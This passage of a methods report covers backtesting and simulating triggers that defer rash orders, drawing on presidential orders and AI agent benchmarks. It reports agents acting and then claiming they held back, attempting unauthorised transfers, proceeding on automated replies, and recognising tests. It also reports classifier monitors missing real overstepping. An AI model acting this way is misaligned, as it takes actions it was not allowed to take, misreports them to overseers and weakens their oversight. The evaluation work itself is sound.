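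In *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025) checked whether agencies published a final rule (a binding regulation) in response to 103 executive orders issued between 1988 and 2004. Agencies with more legal protection from presidential control were less responsive to orders that the White House had drawn up without them. Responsiveness also depended on how specific the order was and whether the agency had the capacity to comply. A missing rule could therefore mean that officials stalled, that the order was vague, or that the agency was short of staff.

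Late execution is also an unclear sign of deliberate delay, because it is so common. In 2017 agencies were meeting only about half of the deadlines in President Trump's orders, according to The Intercept's *Trump Assigned Himself an Awful Lot of Homework That Isn't Getting Done* (2017). Agencies also refused to release some of the reports they claimed to have delivered, so outsiders couldn't always check those claims.

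National security directives are closer to the grave orders that an evaluator most wants to test, but pooling the available ones would test a trigger mostly on directives from the Reagan administration. *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology* (2025), which tests whether software can find strategic signals in such directives, had 297 from the Reagan administration, 67 from the Bush administration and 40 from the Clinton administration.

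### Orders that courts suspended

Court orders that suspend a president's instructions appear to be a ready-made set of deferrals, because they are public and dated and the president knows about them. *Executive (Dis)Order*, an analysis by States United, an advocacy group that opposes many of the orders it covers, counts 292 executive orders between January 20, 2025 and October 22, 2026. Challengers have taken at least 34 of them to federal court.

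A later court ruling can settle whether an order was legal, but not whether it was rash. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency powers law Trump had used to impose tariffs doesn't authorise them. Trump then imposed new tariffs under a second law and, when a court struck those down, under a third. His persistence suggests that a few days' reflection would not have changed his aim, although reflection with good lawyers might have changed the legal basis he chose.

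Suspensions also begin and end for reasons unrelated to the quality of an order. In June 2026 a federal court blocked parts of an order on mail ballots and voter lists. The Supreme Court lifted the block in August because the states had sued before anyone had implemented the order. An evaluator who used suspension as the label for rashness would have changed this order's label from rash to sound after that ruling.

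The absence of a suspension means even less for older orders. *Reviewing Presidential Orders* explains that courts have no coherent framework for reviewing presidential orders, and that until recently litigants generally waited for an agency to act on an order before suing. A 1985 presidential order that no court suspended may never have come before a judge.

How an order was prepared can be better evidence of rashness than how a court later ruled on it. In January 2017 Trump signed an order restricting entry from seven majority-Muslim countries. White House officials drafted it and apparently never sent it to the budget office, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, although Justice Department lawyers cleared it. Courts blocked the order and the administration eventually replaced it. A panel judging whether the order was rash should give weight to the lack of budget office review,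 which the issuer could have corrected at the time, and should not see the courts' decisions.

### What the records leave out

Every collection of issued orders has a selection problem. In *The Importance of Studying Things That Don't Happen*, Mayer points out that researchers who look only at published orders can't see what happened between a proposal and a decision not to issue it.

Including drafts that lawyers stopped can change a trigger's score substantially. Suppose the invented organisation issued 2,000 orders last year, and its lawyers talked issuers out of another 100 drafts, 30 of which were rash. The trigger would have held 40 of those drafts, including 27 of the rash ones. Adding the drafts to the test raises the trigger's precision from 28% to 39% and its recall from 70% to 79%. An organisation that plans to keep its lawyers should use the figures for issued orders alone. The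 figures that include drafts are more relevant to an AI agent that receives instructions before any lawyer has read them.

Spoken orders are harder to recover than drafts. Gary Cohn, Trump's chief economic adviser, twice took papers off the president's desk so that he wouldn't sign them. One would have withdrawn the US from a trade agreement with South Korea, and the other from NAFTA. People know about this because the journalist Bob Woodward reported it. If Cohn had told nobody and Trump had forgotten, the archives would probably show nothing. A president's public words may also be hard to classify. Mayer recalls that under Trump, nobody was quite sure whether a tweet was a formal statement of policy or a direct order.

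Officials can also shape an order before anyone gives it. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, later wrote that Defense Secretary James Mattis was slow to supply options for a strike on Syria in April 2018, and that there was no time left to develop alternatives to the option Mattis preferred. If Bolton is right, the delay prevented a different order, which an evaluator can't include in the data because it was never given.

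Written orders can also be missing from the collections. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) warns that presidential memoranda may or may not appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Presidents also change which form they use. Barack Obama relied more on memoranda after critics attacked his executive orders, while in 2025 Trump issued executive orders that earlier presidents might have put out as press releases. An evaluator who counts only executive orders could mistake a change in form for a change in how often presidents give orders.

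People are more likely to record dramatic delays, because officials have more reason to write about stopping a disaster than about holding up a sound order for a month. Suppose officials in the invented organisation had stalled 100 orders, 28 of them rash, and that memoirs later mentioned half of the rash orders but only one in 12 of the others. A historian would find 14 rash orders and six sound ones, and would conclude that officials were right to delay 70% of the time, when the true figure is 28%. An evaluator can therefore use famous cases in which a delay prevented a disaster to check whether a trigger works as intended, but shouldn't include them in an estimate of precision.

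### Decision process and crisis outcomes

Triggers often rely on the idea that hurried or careless decisions turn out worse. Political psychologists have tested this idea on international crises, which have high stakes and which historians have written about extensively.

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how US presidents made decisions in 19 crises after the Second World War. They looked for seven symptoms of defective decision making, such as a poor search for information, biased treatment of the information available and a lack of contingency plans. Outside experts rated each outcome by its effect on US vital interests and on international conflict. Crises with many symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

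Nineteen cases leave a lot of room for chance. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear link. To find a 95% interval for it, statisticians convert r to a quantity z, add and subtract a margin that depends on the number of cases n, and convert the two ends back:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

With 19 cases, the margin is 0.49. The table gives the resulting intervals for three possible correlations, and the intervals for a study of 31 cases.

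| Correlation in the sample | 95% interval, 19 cases | 95% interval, 31 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.18 to 0.66 | −0.06 to 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 to 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 to 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.84 |

A correlation of 0.5 would usually count as strong in social science, but in a sample of 19 crises it would be compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.78 or as low as 0.06, which would be too weak to be useful for a trigger. Suppose the invented organisation scored all 2,000 orders for poor process and deferred the worst 100. Suppose also that the scores and the rashness of orders both follow bell curves, and that the 40 rashest orders count as rash. The trigger would defer about 12 of those 40 if the true correlation were 0.5, about 25 if it were 0.78, and about three if it were 0.06, hardly better than the two expected from random deferral.

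The quality of the data is also in doubt. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best documented of the 19 cases. Welch argued that new evidence showed Herek and colleagues' sources to be incomplete, and questioned their criteria for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which also concentrated on that crisis.

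Whoever was right about Cuba, a single case can't change a strong correlation much. If the other 18 crises showed no link, adding one that was two standard deviations from the average on both measures would produce a correlation of only about 0.17. Welch's objection is more serious for the other 18, because if the sources were inadequate for the best documented crisis, they were probably worse for the rest.

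Later releases confirm how much the early accounts of the Cuban missile crisis missed. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, introduced transcripts of meetings that President Kennedy had secretly taped. Most of those present did not know they were being recorded. Before then, scholars relied heavily on memoirs. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, insiders who wrote in the 1970s cared less about polishing Kennedy's legacy than their predecessors did, but still claimed a victory. Dobbs, in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, still finds many accounts incomplete, inaccurate and too focused on the rational people at the centre.

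Gaps in the sources could bias the correlation in either direction. Random gaps would add noise and make the link look weaker than it is. But people who took part in a success like to describe their careful deliberation, and historians of a fiasco look for blunders, so their accounts would create a link even if process made no difference. Critics raised a similar objection to Irving Janis's earlier book on groupthink (the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts), because he knew how each case had ended when he searched it for signs of groupthink. Blinding the reviewers doesn't remove the bias in the books they read.

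In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They coded each decision process from case studies, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. Stress and time limits mattered very little to the outcome or to how well the group handled information. Group structure and information handling were both significantly related to outcomes. They later extended the research to 39 cases across nine administrations in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, and again concluded that the decision process affects outcomes.

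Laboratory evidence on haste suggests the opposite. *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Renshon and Renshon, 2008) describes an experiment in which two groups had the same amount of time for a task, but researchers told one group it would have to hurry. That group came up with fewer alternatives and thought less about consequences.

The conflict may arise because presidents have staff who keep looking for alternatives when the president is rushed. It may also arise because nearly every crisis is rushed, so a sample of crises varies too little in haste to show its effect. In addition, with only 31 cases, a simple test would detect a true correlation of 0.3 between time pressure and bad outcomes only about 37% of the time. The result is a reason to doubt triggers based on haste alone, but it doesn't show that haste is harmless in ordinary orders.

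Both groups in the experiment had the same number of minutes, so a trigger such as "defer anything decided in under an hour" would have treated them identically. Asking the issuer whether the decision felt rushed, or recording how many alternatives anyone wrote down, might work better.

Criteria based on process have somewhat more support. An evaluator could test a rule that defers orders when no affected department has seen the draft, or when the file contains only one option. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), a follow-up to the study of 19 crises, suggests further candidates, since it links errors in handling information to leaders without a tradition of impartiality and groups without methodical procedures. (Because it builds on the earlier crisis data, it is not independent confirmation.)

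An order that comes from a poor process isn't necessarily rash. Renshon and Renshon report the political scientist Alexander George's view that a sound decision doesn't always require a thorough search of the options or consensus among advisers. A leader may have rejected some options earlier, for good reasons. A trigger based on short files would hold such decisions, though reviewers using the panel test might well pass them. The crisis studies can't show how often this happens, because they measured whether things turned out badly, not whether anyone should have stopped the decision.

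### Running the backtest

The steps below test an already designed trigger on old orders from a company or a government.

1. *Fix the trigger.* The evaluator writes down the exact rule and its cutoff, along with the number of versions the designers tried, before running it on the test orders. If an AI model applies the rule, the document should name the model and include the full instructions. Every input must be something that an official could have known on the day. An order's amount or the number of people it covers will usually qualify, but the significance estimates described above don't.

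2. *Collect orders as first given.* The version to test is the earliest one that the issuer expected others to carry out, because later versions may already include the corrections that a pause is supposed to produce. For a presidential order, this might be a draft that the White House sent to clearance or an instruction in the minutes of a meeting. The set should include orders that the issuer later dropped. The evaluator should list these separately from issued orders, since rash orders are probably more common among them, and should note any period for which files are missing.

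3. *Restrict the inputs to what was then known.* Archivists often file later letters with the original papers, so somebody who won't label the orders should remove everything dated after the decision. A catalogue title such as "the travel ban litigation" also gives away what happened. If the trigger uses an AI model, the evaluator must check whether the model already knows the order from its training data.

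4. *Split by date.* Designers can use the older orders, and the evaluator keeps the later ones for the test. A random split is worse because related orders would end up in both halves. States United lists five executive orders from 2025 that imposed or changed tariffs under the same emergency powers law. A trigger tuned on three of them would probably recognise the other two, and its score would look like skill. The split should fall between such groups, even if that makes the halves unequal.

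5. *Label blind.* Reviewers follow the same blind protocol as for recent orders, with random samples of those that the trigger would have deferred and those it would have let through. Software can help find relevant passages, but people should make the judgments. In the study of national security directives, analysts found strategic signals in 17 of the Bush administration's 67, while the software found them in 24. Among the 40 from the Clinton administration, the counts were five and eight. If software exaggerated the number of rash orders to the same extent, the estimated base rate would be too high by roughly half.

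6. *Report results by administration and by subject.* One busy administration can dominate an average. Trump issued more executive orders in the first 21 months of his second term than Obama did in eight years. Subject matters because a trigger may work well on trade and badly on defence. Kaufman and Rogowski use a list of 20 policy areas, and *Echoes in the Sky* (2026) applied a related scheme to 258 orders signed between January 2025 and May 2026, with two researchers checking the results.

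The evaluator should report these breakdowns separately, because combining them would make the groups too small. The 500 issued orders that Rudalevige studied span about 14 presidents, so dividing them by both president and 20 subjects would produce about 280 groups averaging fewer than two orders each.

Orders on the same subject can also have opposite effects. The Leadership Conference points out that presidents have used executive orders both to violate civil rights and to advance them. An order in 1942 led to the incarceration of more than 100,000 Japanese Americans, and one in 1948 called for equal treatment in the armed forces. A trigger that deferred every large order on civil rights would have delayed both. The breakdown should therefore show how many orders in each subject reviewers called rash and how many they passed, with an interval for each figure.

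Like a silent run, a backtest can't show what the issuers would have done during a pause, but a few orders that officials did delay provide some evidence.

### The order to leave Syria

Trump's December 2018 order to withdraw from Syria is among the best-known recent cases, and critics often call it rash. The United States had about 2,000 troops there supporting a mainly Kurdish force against the Islamic State. *Trump at (Bureaucratic) War* (Mannes, Guy and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the events. On December 14, during a phone call with Turkey's president, Trump told Bolton to plan an immediate withdrawal that would take no more than 30 days. On December 18, senior advisers met at the Pentagon instead of the White House to avoid attention, and agreed to start contacting allied governments. Some of those governments then complained to the White House. Trump announced the withdrawal on Twitter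 on December 19, but US troops were still in Syria nearly a year after he left office.

Triggers based on size or irreversibility would have held this order. A trigger based on conflict with the issuer's earlier aims probably would not have, because Trump had wanted for years to leave Syria. A panel that accepted this aim might still call the order rash because of its 30-day deadline, which he set during a phone call before anyone had drawn up a plan.

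A short deferral probably would not have changed Trump's mind. Five days passed between the instruction to Bolton and the announcement, and he went ahead anyway. But those days were not much like an open deferral, because his advisers spent part of them organising resistance away from the White House. Mannes and colleagues suggest that he may have gone public to forestall that resistance. An open notice setting out the risks to the Kurds and the time needed to move 2,000 people safely might have had a different effect.

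The evidence on what a withdrawal within 30 days would have done is mixed. Bolton believed it would leave a continuing threat from the Islamic State and increase Iran's influence, but he strongly opposed the order and gave these reasons in a memoir he published later. Mannes and colleagues rely heavily on that memoir because Bolton took detailed notes. Those notes make his account of what people said in meetings more reliable, but not his view of what would have happened in Syria.

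A later event partly supports the critics. In October 2019 Trump pulled US troops back from part of the Turkish border, and within days Turkey attacked the Kurdish-led forces there. A full withdrawal ten months earlier might have had the same result. But the comparison is imperfect, because by October 2019 the Islamic State had lost its last territory and Turkey had had more time to prepare.

Delay also carried risks. On January 16, 2019, a suicide bomber killed four Americans in the Syrian town of Manbij, about when a 30-day withdrawal would have been ending. If the withdrawal had stayed on schedule, they might already have left. A list of harms the delay prevented would omit these deaths. An evaluator could reasonably label the order rash based on the evidence available in December 2018, but should mark what would have happened without the delay as unknown.

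### The order to desegregate the armed forces

On July 26, 1948, President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 9981, declaring a policy of equal treatment in the armed forces regardless of race. Most people now regard it as one of the most beneficial orders of the century. It called for action "as rapidly as possible" but set no deadline, and it allowed time to make the changes without damaging efficiency or morale. The Army resisted. It kept a ceiling on the number of Black recruits until 1950, sent segregated units to the Korean War, and did not disband its last all-Black units until 1954.

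The order was large and politically charged, so a trigger based on size would have held it. A trigger based on haste might have held it too, because Truman signed it less than two weeks after his party's convention and in the middle of an election campaign. The fuller record makes it look much less hasty. In 1947 a committee Truman had appointed recommended ending segregation in the forces. There had also been a wartime trial in 1945, when Black volunteers fought in platoons attached to white companies in Europe. Most of the white officers and sergeants the Army later surveyed thought the volunteers had done well. A panel reading only what was available in July 1948 would have had good reasons to let the order proceed.

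The evidence on what prompt action would have done is better here than for Syria, because the Air Force integrated faster than the Army. It began in 1949 and broke up most of its all-Black units within about a year, without the serious disorder that opponents had predicted. When Army commanders in Korea began to mix their units, researchers working for the Army found that integration made the units more effective.

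Neither comparison shows for certain what would have happened if the Army had begun in 1948. The Air Force was a newer service with a smaller proportion of Black members. In Korea, heavy losses put pressure on white units to accept Black replacements, and peacetime bases in the American South weren't under that pressure. Still, both comparisons suggest that the Army could have moved sooner. Every year of delay kept tens of thousands of soldiers in segregated units, which was a harm whatever the effect on military performance.

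In a backtest, an evaluator should estimate the harm from the pause that the trigger would impose, and should not count those six years. If a trigger had held Truman's order for three days, he would probably have confirmed it on July 29, and the Army would have resisted just as it did. The harm from the needless deferral would have been the three-day delay and anything opponents did during it to hinder the order. Historical delays can still show how much harm long obstruction can do.

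## Testing a trigger on simulated orders

Simulation can supply data that historical records usually lack. The designer writes the orders and plants a flaw in some of them, such as a skipped check, so every order is labeled as flawed or not before the trigger runs. People or AI agents then carry out the orders in a mock workplace where no real money moves. They can carry out each order once immediately and once after a hold, so the designer can compare the results. The designer can also write hundreds of grave orders in a month.

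Most published tests of this kind are of AI agents. An agent that stops to ask before it acts is in effect applying a trigger, so the same methods can test an order-deferral trigger.

### Paired cases

Each paired case has two orders that differ in one detail. The trigger should hold one and let the other through, and it gets credit only if it does both.

A trigger that never holds an order misses every rash one, so it gets no pair right. A trigger that holds every order also scores zero, because it holds the sound ones too. A trigger that holds each order independently with probability h gets a pair right with probability h × (1 − h), which is at most 25%.

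Many agent tests lack this protection. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian complain that an agent that guesses a missing record number correctly scores as well as one that checked. They also cite a finding that graders of web agents gave zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card.

*AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in a pair differ only in the instruction, the data or the tools. The agent should do one task and refuse or ask a question on the other. A program searches the agent's log for actions that changed something, and an AI judge reads the agent's final message. If the task it should not do involves changing something, the agent has to hold back and say that it is doing so.

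Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, getting both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. Newer models have since replaced most of these models. Across all the models tested, agents completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but stopped properly in only 59.1% of the cases where they should have stopped. A model that completed the sound half of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the other half.

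Scores were lower in the high-stakes category, the one closest to what a deferral trigger is meant to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro again scored highest, at 53.3%, while the 17 models averaged about 36% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 6.7%. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a model that scored 53% could have a true rate anywhere from under 40% to nearly 70%.

In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it took the critical action and then told the user it had held back. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly one in ten runs on tasks that involved changing something. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have the money. An evaluator who read only the final messages could have counted some of these runs as successes,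 so a test of a trigger should check that the hold began before any part of the order took effect.

### Precision and recall for questions

Holding an order often means asking its issuer a question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measure how well agents choose their questions. They took 300 programming and database tasks and hid three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in total. A gap might be a missing value, an ambiguous request or two instructions that conflict. The agent can question a simulated colleague, which is an AI model that answers only if the question targets one of the gaps. The two rates are:

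precision = questions that target a gap / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved by a question / all gaps

Ask-F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either rate is low. If an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of the gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table shows the results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent got it right at least once in three attempts.

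| Model | Solved with nothing hidden | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The two GPT models rarely asked questions, while Gemini found most of the gaps but wasted nearly two-thirds of its questions. On the programming tasks, no model found more than 36.2% of the gaps or solved more than 9.4% of the tasks when it had to ask. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for useful questions and penalties for irrelevant ones. Both rates improved, even on the kind of task it hadn't trained on.

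In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task's description but couldn't inspect the database, and its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only once the agent started inspecting the database. A trigger that reads only the text of an order will probably miss many rash orders for the same reason.

Models have improved quickly since then. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33. The score appears to be the percentage of tasks solved. Better models may not explain all of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.6 also rose, from about 24% in the original results to 38.33. But an agent must resolve every gap in a task to solve it, so the best models must now find most of the gaps.

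HiL-Bench lowers an agent's precision score for unnecessary questions, but it can't show how often the agent would interrupt a sound order, because every task contains a problem the agent should ask about. A version adapted to orders should include some that need no question.

### Confirmation rates from AI developers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report how often the company's agents ask for confirmation when company policy requires them to.

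| Action | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100% | 100% |
| High-stakes messages | 99.9% | 98% |
| Confirmations in general | 91% | 94% |

These figures measure recall, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% in every row. Neither document gives the share of confirmations that were needless. The three-point rise in the last row isn't clear evidence of progress, because OpenAI said the 91% was an underestimate caused by limitations of the test.

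OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports how often its models caused unwanted outcomes with and without a written policy on when to ask. The models were given tasks in mock workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. It helped the older model far more, mostly because the newer one made fewer errors without it. These figures also don't count needless confirmations.

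Asking permission also does little good if the agent doesn't wait for an answer. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated setting. The model asked the user's permission for certain actions 81% of the time, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had identified the messages as automated.

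People can be just as careless about giving permission. The website Hyrax describes an Anthropic test in which people reviewed an AI agent's commands and blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. An automated classifier blocked 937, or 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A simulation of a trigger should therefore include the issuer's response to the notice and run long enough for the issuer to tire of notices.

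### Building a paired test for rash orders

Suppose the invented organisation wants to test its trigger on orders to cancel a contract. In every case, the head of procurement orders staff to end a supplier's $180,000 contract today. Cancelling costs a $20,000 fee and is irreversible. Except where the table lists a change, she has read the contract, accepts the fee, has a replacement ready and gives missed deliveries as her reason.

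| Detail varied | Version to hold | Version to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | She sends the order four minutes after a complaint arrives and hasn't opened the contract | She sends it after two days, with a note that the fee is worth paying |
| Anger | Her only reason is that the supplier's director insulted her that morning | The insult is in the file, but her reason is three missed deliveries |
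| Missing information | Nobody has asked whether another supplier can deliver by Monday | Another supplier has agreed in writing to deliver by Monday |
| Earlier aims | Last month she told staff to keep this supplier until autumn, and the order doesn't mention it | The order says that it replaces last month's instruction |

In the haste pair, changing only the time stamp would not always change the correct answer, so the quick version also needs a flaw that a slower issuer would have noticed, which here is the unread fee. An angry tone alone doesn't make a well-founded order rash either. The file for the anger pair mentions the insult in both versions so that a trigger can't get the pair right by searching for rude words.

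The set also needs urgent orders that the trigger should let through. In one, someone has stolen the supplier's password and is placing false orders under the contract, at a cost of $5,000 an hour. The head of procurement rightly cancels the contract within four minutes. In a matching case, she marks her order "URGENT", but the file gives no reason why it can't wait until Monday. A trigger fails the first case if it holds every order written quickly, and the second if it releases every order marked urgent.

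Once the cases exist, the designer should check them for unintended differences like those in Pochampally's pairs. One simple check is whether a crude rule, such as "hold the shorter message", does much better than 50% at picking out the rash versions. If it does, the trigger could score well without detecting rashness. *AgentAbstain* goes further by running each sound task in software to confirm that an agent can finish it. For the tasks where the agent should stop, a second AI model searches for reasons why stopping would be wrong. Three people then reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged between 94 and 98 of them well designed. For orders, a blind panel should judge both versions in each pair, with different reviewers seeing each version, and the designer should drop pairs on which the panel disagrees with the intended answer.

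The trigger should process each version in a separate session, because an AI model that sees both can work out which detail changed. The results for each detail should also stay separate. A trigger that gets 36 of 40 haste pairs right (90%) and 8 of 40 earlier-aims pairs right (20%) has an overall paired accuracy of 55%, which is far from its accuracy on either detail.

Varying one detail at a time shows what the trigger responds to, but real rash orders often combine several faults. For example, an angry issuer is also likely to be in a hurry. After testing the single-detail pairs, the designer can add orders that combine details. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test of a coding agent that used such combinations. The test varied four routine tasks by how specific the instruction was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was, giving 32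 versions of each task, or 128 scenarios.

### War games and simulated leaders

A designer who writes every order can include only the kinds of rashness they have thought of. In a war game, the orders come from players acting as leaders in an invented crisis. A control team decides what happens after each move, and it knows which reports are false and what the other side intends. If a player orders a strike because of a false report that an adviser could have checked in ten minutes, that order is a good candidate for a rash order that nobody scripted. A panel should still label it, since players can lose a game even when their orders are sound.

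The players may not behave like the people they represent. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examined declassified records of Cold War games and found that the US officials and experts who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Real leaders have shown the same restraint since 1945. This is some evidence that games with experienced players can be realistic, but it concerns a single extreme decision and provides little evidence about whether players cancel contracts in anger as often as managers do. Players also know that nobody will die, and games compress days of events into hours, so hurried orders are probably more common in games than in real life.

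Language models can play leaders much more cheaply than people can. An evaluator can save the simulation when a model gives an order, then continue it 100 times with a pause and 100 times without one. Human players can't repeat a crisis this way because they remember what happened.

But models have been poor stand-ins for particular people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) presented the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 100 national security experts and to language models. The experts and models broadly agreed but differed significantly on individual actions. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, and the discussions they simulated were implausibly harmonious. A simulation can't show whether a deferral trigger distinguishes a reckless issuer from a cautious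 one if both give the same orders. It also can't test a rule that holds orders when someone has objected if the simulated advisers never argue.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run invented countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Today's models are far more capable and may behave differently, so an evaluator has to repeat the comparison with whichever model will play the issuer.

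One way to simulate orders is to replay real decisions. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using simulated responses from the surrounding software. To check realism, it showed an AI judge the original and the replay and asked which was real. The judge picked the replay as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. An organisation could replay past orders in the same way and ask people who know the issuer to pick the real ones.

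A simulated issuer can write plausible messages and still withdraw too many orders, so it is better to compare its decisions with those of real issuers. It can be given the files of the 100 orders that the trigger actually deferred, each cut off just before the real issuer decided what to do. The real issuers withdrew 18. If the simulated issuer withdraws 45, the simulation overstates how often a pause leads to a withdrawal. If it withdraws 18 but mostly different ones, it matches the real rate but not the issuers' judgment about which orders to withdraw.

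### Why simulated results may not carry over

A planted label reflects the case writer's idea of rashness, so the test is circular if the same person designs the trigger. Someone else should write the cases and base some on real incidents. Anthropic, for example, keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents overstepped, such as trying to change a live database or deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction.

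Planted flaws can also be easier to detect than real ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a mode in which a classifier screens a coding agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve them. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic found that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With only 52 cases, the true rate for real actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The two sets also contain different kinds of action, which may explain part of the gap.

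A designer can just as easily make the cases harder than real ones. The outside test that BestHub reports used scenarios with authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Auto mode blocked 27 of 142 unauthorised actions (19%) and 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%), so it was no better than chance on these cases. On 10,000 real actions, gu-log gives a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The classifier's miss rate was about 6%, 17% or 81% depending on the cases, and its false alarm rate was 0.4% or 20%. Anyone who quotes an error rate from a simulation should describe how the designer built the cases.

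Agents may also behave better because they recognise a test. In OpenAI's replays, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of suspecting an evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Excluding cases with these signs hardly changed the main result, that Astra received about half as many serious flags as its predecessor. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. In tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, Astra expressed such suspicions in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests weren't substantial evidence about the model either way.

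Unlike a fixed rule such as "hold any payment above $50,000", an AI model that applies a vaguer rule can recognise a test, and so can a simulated issuer or an employee in a drill. The organisation can make recognition less likely by sending simulated orders through the normal inbox in the normal format, with a block at a later step so that nobody carries them out. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when.

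### Converting simulated rates to a real base rate

Half the orders in a paired test are rash, but in a real organisation the share may be 2%. Recall and the false alarm rate can carry over if the simulated orders resemble the real ones, but precision needs converting. This is simplest with odds:

odds that a held order is rash = odds that any order is rash × (recall / false alarm rate)

For a trigger with a recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 3.7%, the ratio in brackets is about 19.

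| Share of orders that are rash | Odds before the trigger | Odds among held orders | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 0.39 to 1 | 28% |
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | 0.10 to 1 | 9% |

The same trigger therefore has a precision of 95% in the test and 28% in the invented organisation.

Paired accuracy can't be converted in this way, because it merges the two kinds of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same paired accuracy in *AgentAbstain*, but Gemini failed 9.5% of the sound tasks and stopped properly on 65.4% of the others, while Opus failed 23.5% and stopped properly on 79.0%. If 2% of orders were rash and every failure on a sound task were a needless hold, Gemini's precision would be about 12% and Opus's about 6%. This assumption overstates needless holds, because agents also fail by making mistakes.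 Test reports should therefore give the two rates separately.

A small error in the false alarm rate can cause a large error in precision when rash orders are rare. Suppose a trigger holds 70 of the 100 rash orders in a paired test and four of the 100 sound ones. At a base rate of 2%, its precision is about 26%. But four in 100 is consistent with a true false alarm rate from about 1% to 10%, which puts precision between 13% and 56%. Uncertainty about recall moves precision only between 23% and 29%. Adding sound orders to the test therefore improves the precision estimate more than adding rash ones. Most of the added orders should be ordinary ones, because the sound order in each pair is deliberately similar to a rash one.

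The organisation's own log provides a large supply of ordinary orders. The simulated rates predict that the trigger will hold 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.037, or about 5%, of real orders. If it actually holds 12%, the simulated false alarm rate was too low. The evaluator can then skip that rate and use the observed share:

precision = base rate × recall / share of orders held

With 12% of orders held, precision is 0.014 / 0.12, or about 12%. Only the recall now comes from the simulation, and it is probably too high if real rash orders are subtler than the planted ones. If the trigger holds 5% of orders as predicted but catches only 40% of the real rash ones, its precision is 16% instead of 28%.

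## Weighing the two kinds of error and comparing with human stalling

To decide whether holding 28 rash orders a year justifies 72 needless pauses, the invented organisation has to put a value on each.

### Break-even precision

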